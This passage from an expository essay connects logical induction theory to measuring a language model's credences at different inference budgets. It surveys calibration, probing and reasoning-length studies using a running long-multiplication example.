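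A reasoner can also fake calibration, improving a poor record at 80% by giving a credence of 0.8 to some claims it is certain are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result, recurring unbiasedness. For every efficient way of selecting infinitely many sentences, including selection by price, the difference between the average credence in those sentences and the proportion that are true keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero. The difference converges to zero if a polynomial-time machine can compute the outcome of each prediction before the next one is due.

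### Coherence before proof

A logical inductor's credences are fully coherent only in the limit. On any given day, the algorithm prices only finitely many sentences, so it gives a credence of zero to infinitely many theorems. Limit coherence alone would also allow much worse mistakes. For example, a reasoner could be certain that a program outputs 0 and equally certain that it outputs 1, right up until the program finished running.

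Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor does better than this along a sequence of claims. Take the ten claims that the nth digit in a sequence of distant digits of π is 0, 1, and so on up to 9. The axioms imply that exactly one is true. The sum of the inductor's ten credences on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even though no proof yet shows which digit is correct. If the sum repeatedly rose to 1.05, a trader could sell one share in each claim for a total of $1.05 and eventually owe exactly $1. If it repeatedly fell to 0.95, the trader could buy all ten shares instead.

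The general theorem, affine coherence, covers any linear equation or inequality between truth values, provided the coefficients stay within a fixed bound and an efficient program can write the relations out. For example, if A_n implies B_n for every n, the credence in B_n on day n cannot keep falling below the credence in A_n by a fixed margin. In another of the paper's examples, exactly three claims in every group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three. New evidence can change the seven credences separately while their sum stays close to 3.

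The theorem covers only relations that an efficient program can list, so it does not make a logical inductor logically omniscient, even though the axioms imply the correct claim about every digit. A program can easily list the relation "exactly one of these ten claims is true" for each digit, but to list the implication from the axioms to the correct claim, it would have to compute the digits.

### No deadline for a single claim

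These results apply to infinite lists of claims and take effect only after some unspecified day. This makes them hard to use in defining what a reasoner knows at a given time about a single claim, such as one about 4,837 × 6,291. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest assessing a single claim through the lists it belongs to. For instance, the claim that a program outputs 17 on input 32 belongs to one list that varies the input and another that varies the output. Similarly, a claim about the thousands digit of 4,837 × 6,291 belongs to a list of claims about products of 4,837 with other numbers, and to many other lists. But each list has its own day N for each margin of error, and the claim may come before day N on all of them.

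The theorem on finite perturbations makes the difficulty worse. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues note that a logical inductor is still one after every credence on day 23 is set to zero. The theorem allows any finite number of bad days, so an inductor could have a credence of 1 that the thousands digit is 4 on each of its first million days, including the 995,000 days after the proof that it is 9 arrived.

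To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that a trader exploits the original market, and they build another that exploits the altered one. The new trader copies the old trader's formulas, but replaces any reference to a price from the altered days with the original price, which its program stores as a constant. After the altered days, both traders place the same orders, so their net worths differ by at most a fixed amount, which comes from the early trades. Since the old trader's winnings are unlimited, the new trader's are too.

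We could respond by choosing one algorithm and treating its credences on day n as the right ones. This would give a definite answer for every claim the algorithm had priced, but the answers would depend on the order in which it lists traders and tries out prices, which the theory doesn't specify.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor, no computer program can calculate a deadline for learning each theorem. Such a program would take any sentence φ and any margin ε and return a day f(φ, ε) such that, if φ is a theorem, the inductor's credence in φ is above 1 − ε on every later day.

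The proof also uses the fact that if the axioms don't prove a sentence, a logical inductor's credence in it settles below 1. To enforce this, a trader sells one share when the price is above 50 cents, another when it is above 75 cents, another when it is above 87.5 cents, and so on. The most it can lose on each sale is half the limit for the previous one, so it can never lose more than $1 in total. If the price tended to $1, the trader would keep selling forever, and it would keep all the money in the worlds where the sentence is false, some of which always remain plausible.

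No program can compute f. If one existed, we could use it to decide whether the axioms prove any given sentence of arithmetic φ, and no procedure can do that for every sentence. We would run two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a missed deadline, which means a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the credence in φ is still no higher than 1 − 1/b. If φ is a theorem, the first search finds a proof and there are no missed deadlines. If φ isn't a theorem, its credence settles below 1, so for a large enough b it stays below 1 − 1/b from some day on, and the second search finds a missed deadline. Exactly one search succeeds in each case, so the procedure would always give the right answer.

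A better algorithm wouldn't remove this limitation, because the argument applies to any reasoner whose credences are computable, tend to 1 for theorems, and settle below 1 for everything else. The argument doesn't rule out deadlines for narrower classes of sentences, such as claims about the product of two four-digit numbers, which a calculation of known length can decide. But the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee those deadlines either, because a logical inductor remains one even if its credences are made wrong until after a deadline. A test that applies at one budget would have to limit the size of the traders and count finite profits.

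Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor computes each day and how quickly its credences approach their final values, but they leave measuring it as an open problem. They concede that their algorithm, though interesting in theory, is "ultimately impractical", partly because its convergence bounds are poor. The theorems describe what an inductor will eventually learn. The only rate they give is that it learns the nth sentence by day n, and this holds only from some unknown day onward.

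*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, applies logical induction to FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. With a limited budget, FairBot either finds the proof in time or doesn't. The survey suggests that a logical inductor could provide a credence that the other program will cooperate and revise it while the search for proofs continues. The survey keeps the 2016 definition of logical induction, so a program that used a logical inductor would have a credence to act on whenever its budget ran out, but no guarantee that the credence was any good by then.

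## From days of computation to inference budgets

The theorems about logical inductors guarantee nothing about a single claim on a particular day, so they can't establish what a network knows after 500 tokens of reasoning. The spreadsheet of daily credences may still be useful, but making one for a network requires deciding what the columns stand for and how to fill in the cells.

### Reading a credence off a network

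The natural counterpart of a day is an inference budget. It is harder to determine the network's credence in each sentence at each budget. A logical inductor outputs its prices explicitly, but a network asked about the thousands digit of 4,837 × 6,291 only produces a probability distribution over the next token. We therefore need a read-out, which is a procedure that turns the network's state at a given budget into a credence. For instance, we could cut off the model's reasoning after 50 tokens, ask whether the thousands digit is 9, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

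Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, writes this kind of credence as q(φ; c), where φ is a claim and c is the context of the question, such as its format or language. The context matters even for a model that has learned its training text perfectly. Dragonevskiy imagines a body of text by two authors who write equal amounts, disagree about φ and favour different styles. If the author who asserts φ wrote 70% of the text in the first style and 30% in the second, a perfect predictor gives φ credence 0.7 when the question is in the first style and 0.3 when it is in the second. More data would not close the gap, since both numbers are correct predictions of what comes next.

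Dragonevskiy accepts that the model is behaving sensibly, because style is evidence about the author, but points out that a user's choice of style is no evidence about φ, and proposes extra training to remove the gap. Until someone does that training, "the model's credence in φ" has no meaning without a stated read-out. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns and found that irrelevant details could make the answers about ten times as incoherent.

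The notation also needs a place for the budget. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, writes p(· | S) for degrees of belief in mathematical statements given the computing resources S, and notes that logical induction has a similar extra parameter, the number of stages to run. Combining the two notations gives

c(A, b, r),

the credence in claim A at budget b under read-out r. If we hold A and r fixed and vary b, we get a credence curve, which corresponds to one row of the spreadsheet.

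| Logical inductor | Trained network |
|---|---|
| Day n | Inference budget b |
| Price of A on day n | Credence c(A, b, r) |
| One row: the price of A on every day | Credence curve for A |
| One column: all prices on day n | Credences in many claims at budget b |
| Deductive process | The model's working, which may contain mistakes |
| Traders gaining and losing money | No counterpart during inference; changes to the weights during training |

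### Knowing a claim at a budget

A definition of budget-relative knowledge can be put together from these parts. It is a reconstruction and has no established standing. Choose a read-out r, a margin e and a maximum budget B. The model knows a true claim A at budget b if

c(A, b′, r) ≥ 1 − e for every budget b′ from b up to B.

In words, the model's credence is at least 1 − e at budget b and at every larger budget up to the maximum.

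The definition requires the credence to stay high at larger budgets because more reasoning does not always help. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that chain-of-thought reasoning can make models worse at working out hidden rules from a few examples in chess, Texas Hold'em, dice games and blackjack. A model might similarly start out confident in the correct value of a product, then lose that confidence after a mistake in its working. Without the requirement, the definition would count the model as knowing the answer at the smaller budget, even though its credence collapses as soon as it starts to check.

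The maximum budget, B, is necessary because nobody can test every larger budget. Even for a logical inductor, no program can calculate, for each theorem, a day after which the credence in it stays high. A credence that stays high up to 500 tokens may fall at 5,000, so any claim that a model knows something should include B.

*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a logic in which obtaining evidence takes resources, though it deals with neither networks nor credences. In one example, a robot explores a graph, using resources to cross each edge and learning something about the world at each node. A formula in this logic can state that a budget is enough to obtain evidence for a claim. The paper also assumes "resource strengthening", which means that a budget that is enough for some evidence is still enough when anything is added to it. This suits a robot, which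 keeps what it learned at one node when it travels to another. But a network's credence may fall as its budget grows, so the definition has to require separately that the credence stays high, and experimenters have to check that it does.

The running example shows how the definition works. The credences below are invented for illustration.

| Claim about 4,837 × 6,291 | 0 reasoning tokens | 50 tokens | 500 tokens |
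|---|---|---|---|
| It ends in 7 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| It exceeds 30 million | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Its thousands digit is 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Let e be 0.05 and B be 500 tokens, so that the credence has to reach 0.95. The model knows the last digit at once. At 50 tokens it knows the size of the product well enough to compare it with 4,800 × 6,250, and it knows the thousands digit only at 500, after the full multiplication. This removes the contradiction that arose from equating knowledge with correct answers, because the model can be ignorant of the thousands digit at 0 tokens and know it at 500, just as a person can learn something between noon and one o'clock.

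The verdicts depend on e. If e is 0.02, the model doesn't know the size of the product until 500 tokens, and if e is 0.01, it never knows the thousands digit within the maximum budget. The verdicts also depend on budgets that the table leaves out. Suppose that after 25 tokens the model had tried the less helpful estimate 5,000 × 6,000, and its credence that the product exceeds 30 million had dropped to 0.5. The drop would be reasonable, but the table would not show it. The result for the thousands digit is the least secure because it rests on a single reading, taken at the maximum budget of 500 tokens.

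### Thinking longer and training longer

Each day gives an inductor new theorems as well as more computation, and the theorems change how much influence each trader has on later prices. A network's weights, by contrast, are the same at the first reasoning token as at the 500th.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes a language model as a fixed rule, applied repeatedly, that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. If the model always picks the most likely token, and "sat" is the most likely after "The cat", then the prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat" lead to the same text, and it makes no difference whether the model or the user wrote "sat". Højer concludes that models do not reason in the usual sense. Whether or not that follows, the description implies that any difference between a model's credences at 0 and at 500 tokens comes from the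 text it has written in between.

The model's written working therefore has to take the place of the list of proved theorems. It is less reliable, because a model can write down a wrong partial product and build on it, while a deductive process contains only theorems. The working is an even poorer substitute for the traders' gains and losses. Writing that 4,837 × 200 is 967,400 helps the model with the next step, but it doesn't give more weight to whatever part of the network would have guessed that number in advance.

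Training does something closer to that, since it adjusts the weights in response to errors. It can also reduce the work needed at inference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a network that answers questions about probabilities by "amortized inference", which means doing work once, in training, that would otherwise be repeated for every question. For example, it may be easy to calculate how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining, but harder to calculate how likely it is to be raining if the grass is wet. A trained network can learn to give the second answer directly. Similarly, a model with enough practice at multiplication might reach a credence of 0.98 in the thousands digit at 0 tokens instead of 500.

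Training time and inference time therefore need separate indices. Each stage of training has its own table of credences, and within a table only the inference budget varies. An experimenter who compared an early version of a model at 0 tokens with a later version at 500 could not separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking longer.

The lack of feedback during inference considerably weakens the analogy between days of computation and inference budgets. Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs depend on traders that gain or lose money as claims are settled, so if the proofs apply to networks at all, they fit training better than inference. They give no reason to expect a network's credences to improve between 0 and 500 tokens of reasoning. If the credences do improve, it is because training has produced a model that uses its own reasoning well.

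### One question at a time

An inductor has all its prices for a given day at once, whereas a network works on the question it is asked. The three credences in the last column of the multiplication table could come from separate runs, each with its own question and its own 500 tokens, so no single run would contain all three. Alternatively, the experimenter could let the model write one piece of working, make three copies of it, and add a different question to each. The column would then describe a single state: one set of weights and one text.

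The two methods can give different results. If the shared working consisted of 500 tokens of rough estimates, the credence in the thousands digit might still be 0.1, even though the full multiplication would settle all three claims. With separate runs, the model could do the full multiplication whenever it was needed. Separate runs better measure what the model can find out within a budget, while shared working is closer to what it believes at one moment. Shared working is also fairer for checking whether beliefs fit together, since credences from separate runs may disagree only because the runs went differently. Separate runs let the user choose the claim, which is an advantage over the logical induction algorithm.

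Models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same question can lead to many different pieces of working. Højer represents this as a branching diagram, with one credence at 0 tokens and one for each branch at 500. In a set of ten runs, for example, eight might do the multiplication correctly and end with a credence of 0.98 in the 9, while two omit a carry and end with 0.02. The average would be (8 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.02) / 10, or about 0.79, which none of the runs ended with.

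If c(A, b, r) means the average across runs, the model doesn't know the digit at 500 tokens, but if it means the credence in a particular run, the model knows the digit in eight runs out of ten. Both usages make sense, since the average describes the model as a product someone might rely on, and the single run describes what the model can report on one occasion.

An experimenter can follow a single run as it grows or start fresh runs at each budget, and this choice also affects whether a credence stays high. If two runs out of ten are wrong at every length, but not the same two each time, the average credence stays level even though few individual runs keep a high credence throughout.

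### Budgets that cannot be ranked

Budgets made up of layers, tokens and samples don't come in a single order, as days do. Ten samples of 50 tokens contain as many tokens as one run of 500, but no sample can use what another has worked out. Each might only get as far as a rough estimate of the product, in which case a vote on the thousands digit would just combine guesses. But if 50 tokens are enough for the whole task, taking ten samples gives some protection against occasional mistakes, which one long run doesn't.

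Converting every budget into a count of arithmetic operations puts them all in a single order, but it treats ten short samples and one long run as roughly equal, even though they are good for different things. Even the length of a chain of thought can be counted in several ways. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) measured effort in characters and included the final answer. In its puzzles, the model had to find which two variables determined an outcome, and the character count rose with the number of variables. A fixed number of tokens can therefore be plenty for a small problem but not much for a large one of the same kind.

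Majer and colleagues represent budgets by a semiring, an algebra with one operation for using two resources together and another for having a choice between them. For the robot on the graph, making two trips requires the sum of their budgets, while a choice between two trips requires only the smaller budget. Budgets don't have to fall on a single scale. In another example, the resources are sets of user roles that give access to databases, and some of these sets are neither stronger nor weaker than others.

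We can similarly treat a network's budget as a triple of layers, tokens and samples. One budget is larger than another only if it is at least as large in all three respects and larger in at least one. The definition still works if "every larger budget" is read in this sense. A model could then, without inconsistency, know the thousands digit with one sample of 500 tokens but not with ten samples of 50.

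It also matters whether a limit applies to each step or to the total. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model's reasoning as a series of operations that each stay within a computational budget C. It counts everything that any number of these operations can reach, and notes that limiting total computation would be a different convention. Each step of long multiplication is tiny, so a limit on individual steps would put all three claims about the product within reach from the start, along with every digit of π. That would bring back much of logical omniscience. A budget of 500 tokens avoids this because it limits the total.

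### Why high credence is not enough

Suppose a digit of π is so far out that the model can't compute it at any budget up to B. A credence of 0.9 that this digit is not a 7 is exactly right. If the digit is a 3, it is true that the digit is not a 7, but the model doesn't know this because it has no information about this particular digit.

With a margin of 0.05, the definition gives the right result here, because 0.9 is below 0.95. But a smaller margin doesn't solve the problem in general. The right credence that two such digits are not both 7s is 0.99, and that three are not all 7s is 0.999. However small e is, some number of digits pushes the credence above 1 − e, and it stays there at every budget up to B because the model can't compute the digits. Setting e to zero would be too strict, because the last step of a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero. A credence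 based on "yes" and "no" would therefore never quite reach 1, and the model would count as knowing nothing.

The threshold also has odd consequences when claims are combined. If e is 0.1, the model knows nine true claims about the distant digit: that it is not 0, not 1, and so on for every digit except 3. Together these imply that the digit is 3, but the model doesn't know that, because it gives it a credence of only 0.1. This violates a standard axiom, listed in *Belief in the Machine* (2024), that anyone who knows one claim and knows that it implies another also knows the other. A budget-relative definition should break that axiom in some cases, because a model can know the rules of multiplication without yet knowing what they imply about a product. But a limited budget doesn't explain the failure with the digit of π, since combining nine short claims takes hardly any computation and a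 larger budget within the limit wouldn't help.

Philosophers traditionally say that knowledge requires a true belief with adequate justification. *Belief in the Machine* notes that since Edmund Gettier's work, most have agreed that something more is needed, but not on what. For a network, one plausible form of justification is that its credence depends on whether the claim is true. The claim about the last digit passes this test if the model is confident that 4,837 × 6,291 ends in 7 and equally confident that 4,837 × 6,292 doesn't. The claim about two digits of π fails because the model gives a credence of 0.99 to "not both 7s" for every distant pair, including the one pair in a hundred for which it is false.

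A model can still meet the definition of knowledge through a lucky error. In the thousands column of the multiplication, the correct sum is 4 + 5 + 7 + 2 plus a carry of 1, or 19. If the model copies the 5 as a 6 and also forgets the carry, it still gets 19. Having used a method that usually works, it would then have a high credence in the true claim that the digit is 9, and would keep it unless it checked its steps. Most people would hesitate to call this knowledge. The definition can't exclude it, because c(A, b, r) contains no information about how the model reached its answer.

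### Which questions count as similar

The test with two products already goes beyond the claim in question. MacFie argues that this is unavoidable, because uncertainty about a single mathematical question has no useful standard of success. The best possible answer is the truth, which a program can store without doing any reasoning. A program that gives a credence of 1 to "the thousands digit is 9" for every product would be perfect on 4,837 × 6,291 and wrong about most others. To assess a credence of 0.98, we need a class of similar questions so we can check how often claims with that credence are true.

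Garrabrant and colleagues also assess a claim through the lists it belongs to, but their lists are infinite and their results hold only eventually. For a network, the list can be finite. There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, so there are 81 million ordered pairs to multiply. An experimenter can draw a thousand pairs at random, record the model's credences at a budget of 500 tokens, and check them against a calculator's answers. This gives a result for that budget, with some sampling error.

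MacFie recommends judging a method by its average performance over a stated distribution of questions. Judging it by its worst case would perversely favor answering 0.5 to every question, unless the method can solve all of them exactly, because any other credence risks being further from the truth.

For the averaging, MacFie considers scoring rules such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between a credence and the truth value (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. For the pairs of distant digits, a constant credence of 0.99 is perfectly calibrated, because 99% of the claims are true, and it scores 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099. A model that could compute the digits would also be calibrated, but would score close to zero. The definition could therefore require the model to score clearly better at budget b than the best constant credence for the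 class. That would exclude the distant digits of π and keep the last digit of a product.

Whether a credence is well calibrated then depends on the class of problems used to check it. Suppose that, with a budget of 500 tokens, claims to which the network gives a credence of about 0.98 are true 98% of the time across all products of four-digit numbers, but only 85% of the time when the thousands column adds up to 19 or more. The product 4,837 × 6,291 belongs to both classes. The smaller class seems more relevant, but we could keep narrowing it until it contained only this product, and the proportion would then be either 0% or 100%. MacFie lists the choice of a wider problem for an individual question as one source of subjectivity in mathematical credences.

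Choosing the class before looking at the results prevents the worst abuses, but it doesn't show which class is right. MacFie observes that people tend to use the same rules of thumb across many problems, so it makes sense to assess the method rather than the individual answer. On that view, the right class for a network is the set of questions it answers by the same method. But a model may multiply some pairs of numbers step by step and recall other products from its training data, and a table of credences doesn't show which method it used for a given pair.

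## Measuring a network's credence at each budget

Measuring a network's credence across layers, tokens and samples takes more than one method. Researchers decode hidden layers to see what the network has computed partway through a forward pass, force an answer after a set number of tokens to see what it has computed by then, and compare repeated attempts to see how often its answers agree. They can also ask the model how confident it is. Each method gives a number between 0 and 1, but the numbers don't all measure credence in the same thing.

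### Partway through a forward pass

Between layers, a network represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The simplest way to read a hidden state, known since 2020 as the logit lens, is to feed it straight into the network's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. Doing this after layer 20, for example, gives a probability distribution over the next token, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" gives a credence at a budget of 20 layers. But the output step is suited to the format that the last layer produces, so if layer 20 holds the answer in another format, the logit lens will understate what the network knows.

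Other researchers train a translator for the hidden states. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*) introduces one called Tele-Lens, which takes the hidden state at each step of a chain of thought and predicts what comes later, including the final answer and the length of the reasoning. A trained translator can make the opposite mistake to the logit lens. If the hidden state contains the factors 4,837 and 6,291, the translator could learn to multiply the 7 by the 1 itself, and its output would wrongly suggest that the network had worked out the last digit. Training a similar translator on the question alone, without the hidden states, shows how much the translator can work out by itself.

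Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the hidden state whether the model's answer will be right. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022, as Yoon, Kim and colleagues note in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025). Such a probe may only be detecting how hard the question is. Models get fewer multiplications right when there are many carries, so a probe that counted carries would predict correctness fairly well without detecting the model's credence in its answer.

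The work on arithmetic suggests that a network doesn't come to know a product at any single layer. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that some parts of a layer estimate the rough size of an answer while others handle remainders, which determine the last digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate internal pathways for different digit positions in addition and subtraction, even in models that read a number like 147 as a single token. Credences in a product's last digit and in its size may therefore come from different parts of the network, and each needs its own read-out.

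### Answers with no working

To measure a model's credence without written reasoning, an experimenter tells it to answer immediately and supplies the word "Answer:", so that the next token has to begin the answer. The experimenter then records the probability of each possible first token or, in many experiments, only the most likely answer. An answer several tokens long gives the model extra passes, each of which can use the tokens already written. Alibaba's Qwen models write one digit per token, so an eight-digit product takes eight passes. Meta's Llama 3 models put up to three digits in a token and need fewer passes. The experimenter can avoid this problem by asking a yes-or-no question about one digit.

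Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, the largest with a three-digit number times a four-digit one, and had them write only the answer. Accuracy ranged from 25% for Llama-3.2-3B to 61% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The wrong answers were far from random. Those of Qwen3.5-2B missed by only 1.1% on average. For the product 30,429,567, an error of that size is about 335,000, which would leave the answer above 30 million but could easily change its thousands digit. When the same model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote was still correctly even or odd 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance.

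Marking whole answers right or wrong hides this partial knowledge. Asking separate questions might show that Qwen3.5-2B is confident about the product's size and about whether the tens digit is even, but unsure of the digit itself. The finding about even and odd digits was weaker in the smaller Qwen model and absent in the Llama model and Google's Gemma. Qwen3.5-2B itself did no better than chance in the thousands column.

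Larger models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems. It solved 45% when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% with 12,000 reasoning tokens. Stating the problem five times instead of once raised its accuracy without reasoning to 51%, and so did listing the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Rows of dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as the numbers.

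This filler contains no working, so it probably helps by giving the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. The number of layers, and so the number of sequential steps, stays the same. "0 reasoning tokens" therefore doesn't fully describe a budget unless the experimenter also fixes the prompt. More filler isn't always better. On generated arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5 scored 47% with no filler, 59% with a count to 100, and 56% with a count to 1,000.

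Questions that chain facts together show the limit on sequential steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt asked, for example, which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. A model has to recall the age, 86, before it can find the element, radon. With filler, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones correctly, while every model tested was at or near chance on four steps. Adding two facts is easier, since a network can recall both in parallel. Opus 4.5 gave the right total for 86% of these questions, but only 7% of its answers were right when it had to name the element with that atomic number. The models he tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well get further in one pass.

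Facts that models learn late seem harder to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

### Cutting the reasoning short

An experimenter can cut a model off after 50 tokens by inserting the marker that normally ends its reasoning and adding "Answer:". Yoon and colleagues interrupted models this way, but had them state an answer and a confidence level instead of recording the next token's probabilities. In one run, on a question about ancient Athens, a reasoning model gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, wherever they cut its reasoning. Its stated confidence rose when it recalled that Cleisthenes had created the Council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, which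 seems reasonable, and recovered once it had ruled Pericles out.

Models train mostly on finished reasoning, so a model interrupted halfway through a long multiplication may just copy the last number it wrote. If we tell the model its limit in advance, we avoid this problem but measure something different, because the model can then plan for the limit. A model that expects 50 tokens can choose a rough estimate, while one that expects 500 may have written only two partial products when it is stopped at 50.

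Yoon and colleagues cut each finished chain of thought at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length. The halfway point might come after 200 tokens on one question and 2,000 on another, so their results show how confidence develops over a model's own course of reasoning. They don't provide the column of credences at a fixed budget required by the definition of budget-relative knowledge.

### Stated confidence and repeated attempts

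We can ask a model for its confidence even when the company that runs it doesn't reveal token probabilities. Yoon and colleagues had models choose from ten ranges, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Models tend to use only a few of them. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the top two ranges more than 80% of the time. The ranges are also too coarse for some purposes. If we treat the top one as 0.95, no answer can meet a threshold of 0.98.

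A model's stated confidence usually applies to the answer it has just given, and that answer may change. Suppose a model gives 4 as the thousands digit with confidence 0.6, then after more reasoning gives 9 with confidence 0.8. Its credence in 9 rose from at most 0.4 to 0.8, not from 0.6. To plot a credence curve, the experimenter has to ask about the same claim at every budget.

The experimenter can also run the question many times and count how often each answer comes up. If the model answers without reasoning, this only estimates its probability for each answer, which the experimenter could often read directly, but if it reasons first, the count averages over the different reasoning it might write. Yoon and colleagues note that the method works with any model but takes more computation. Establishing a high credence also takes many attempts. If the true rate is 0.9, ten attempts will all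 agree about a third of the time. Ruling out a rate below 0.95 at the usual 5% significance level takes 59 unanimous attempts.

Unanimous answers can also be misleading. A model that always omits the same carry will give the same wrong digit every time. And if the experimenter always selects the most likely token at each step, all the model's attempts will be identical, whatever its probabilities are.

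### Does confidence improve with more reasoning?

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) defines accuracy at budget B as the share of questions the model gets right with that much reasoning, and the overconfidence gap as the model's average stated confidence minus its accuracy. To find the expected calibration error, we group answers by stated confidence and average the absolute differences between each group's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time when it states a confidence of 0.9, that group contributes a difference of 0.2.

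Their own measurements are much less useful. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions at four budgets, and argue that long reasoning can make a model commit to an early guess and grow more and more sure of it. But they report a calibration error that fell to 0.015 at the largest budget and an overconfidence gap above 0.25 at every budget. These can't both be right, because the error can never be smaller than the gap. Overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another when we compute the gap, but not when we compute the error.

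Yoon and colleagues provide better evidence. They compared six reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought, with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On two sets of factual questions, their calibration generally improved from each cut to the next. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and on one set they ended up worse calibrated than with no reasoning.

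The researchers then edited the chains of thought of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They used another model to remove every detour, such as a rejected alternative, and keep only the argument for the final answer. Lower is better for both the calibration error and the Brier score.

| What the model had in front of it | TriviaQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | NonambigQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
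|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.365 |
| Reasoning without detours | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.320 |
| Full reasoning | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.241 |

Removing the detours left accuracy about the same but made the model much more overconfident. Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to considering alternatives. This seems right, though an argument with all its doubts removed would probably make a human reader overconfident too. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of reasoning that explored alternatives. Adding the word "Wait" to make reasoning models continue past their natural stopping point did not reliably help.

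Even with full reasoning, the model's stated confidence on NonambigQA barely beat a constant guess. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.49, the model's overall accuracy, would yield a Brier score of 0.25, while full reasoning scored 0.241. With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence was considerably worse than the constant guess.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about longer reasoning. They took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, hid each one's expert confidence label, and asked models to choose from "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". As they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget, it increasingly overstated the experts' confidence. At its best budget it got 45% of the labels right, against 25% by chance.

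The two results are compatible because Yoon and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its own answers, whereas Lacombe and colleagues measured its guesses about other people's confidence in statements, not its own credences in them. The model Lacombe and colleagues tested may also have lacked the information it needed for thinking to help. With web search, the same model got 88% of the labels right, perhaps because it could find the published sentences with their labels attached.

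### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Reasoning greatly improves accuracy on some problems. In the puzzles that Hu and colleagues used, the accuracy of direct answers soon fell to chance or to zero as the number of variables grew, while reasoning models stayed almost perfect. But part of that difference comes from training, since the reasoning models have different weights from the models that answered directly.

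In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) searched for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one task, the prompt says that you have, for example, an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with no reasoning, but only 85–90% at its longest reasoning lengths. When the distraction was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady or improved on both versions when the researchers set its reasoning level.

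In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. The best predictor is hours of study, with a correlation of 0.73. With longer reasoning, Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it a few examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They first requested a budget, with phrases such as "think harder" and a maximum number of tokens. They then left the length up to the model, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Accuracy often declined more steeply with the second method. On the fruit questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shorter answers to 30% on its longer ones.

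That drop doesn't show that length caused the errors, because a run that goes wrong early may continue longer as a result. The longest of five runs would then tend to be the worst even if extra tokens were harmless. Requesting a budget avoids this problem, but telling a model to think harder may suggest that the question is harder than it looks. Opus 4 got worse on the fruit questions under both methods, so the effect looks real for that model and task.

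Opus 4's accuracy on logic puzzles with a grid of clues rose, fell, then rose again as the requested budget increased. An experimenter who stopped at the first peak or at the dip would have drawn the wrong conclusion. On standard arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed high as reasoning lengthened. Long multiplication is probably more like those problems than like counting fruit among distractions, although Gema and colleagues didn't test it.

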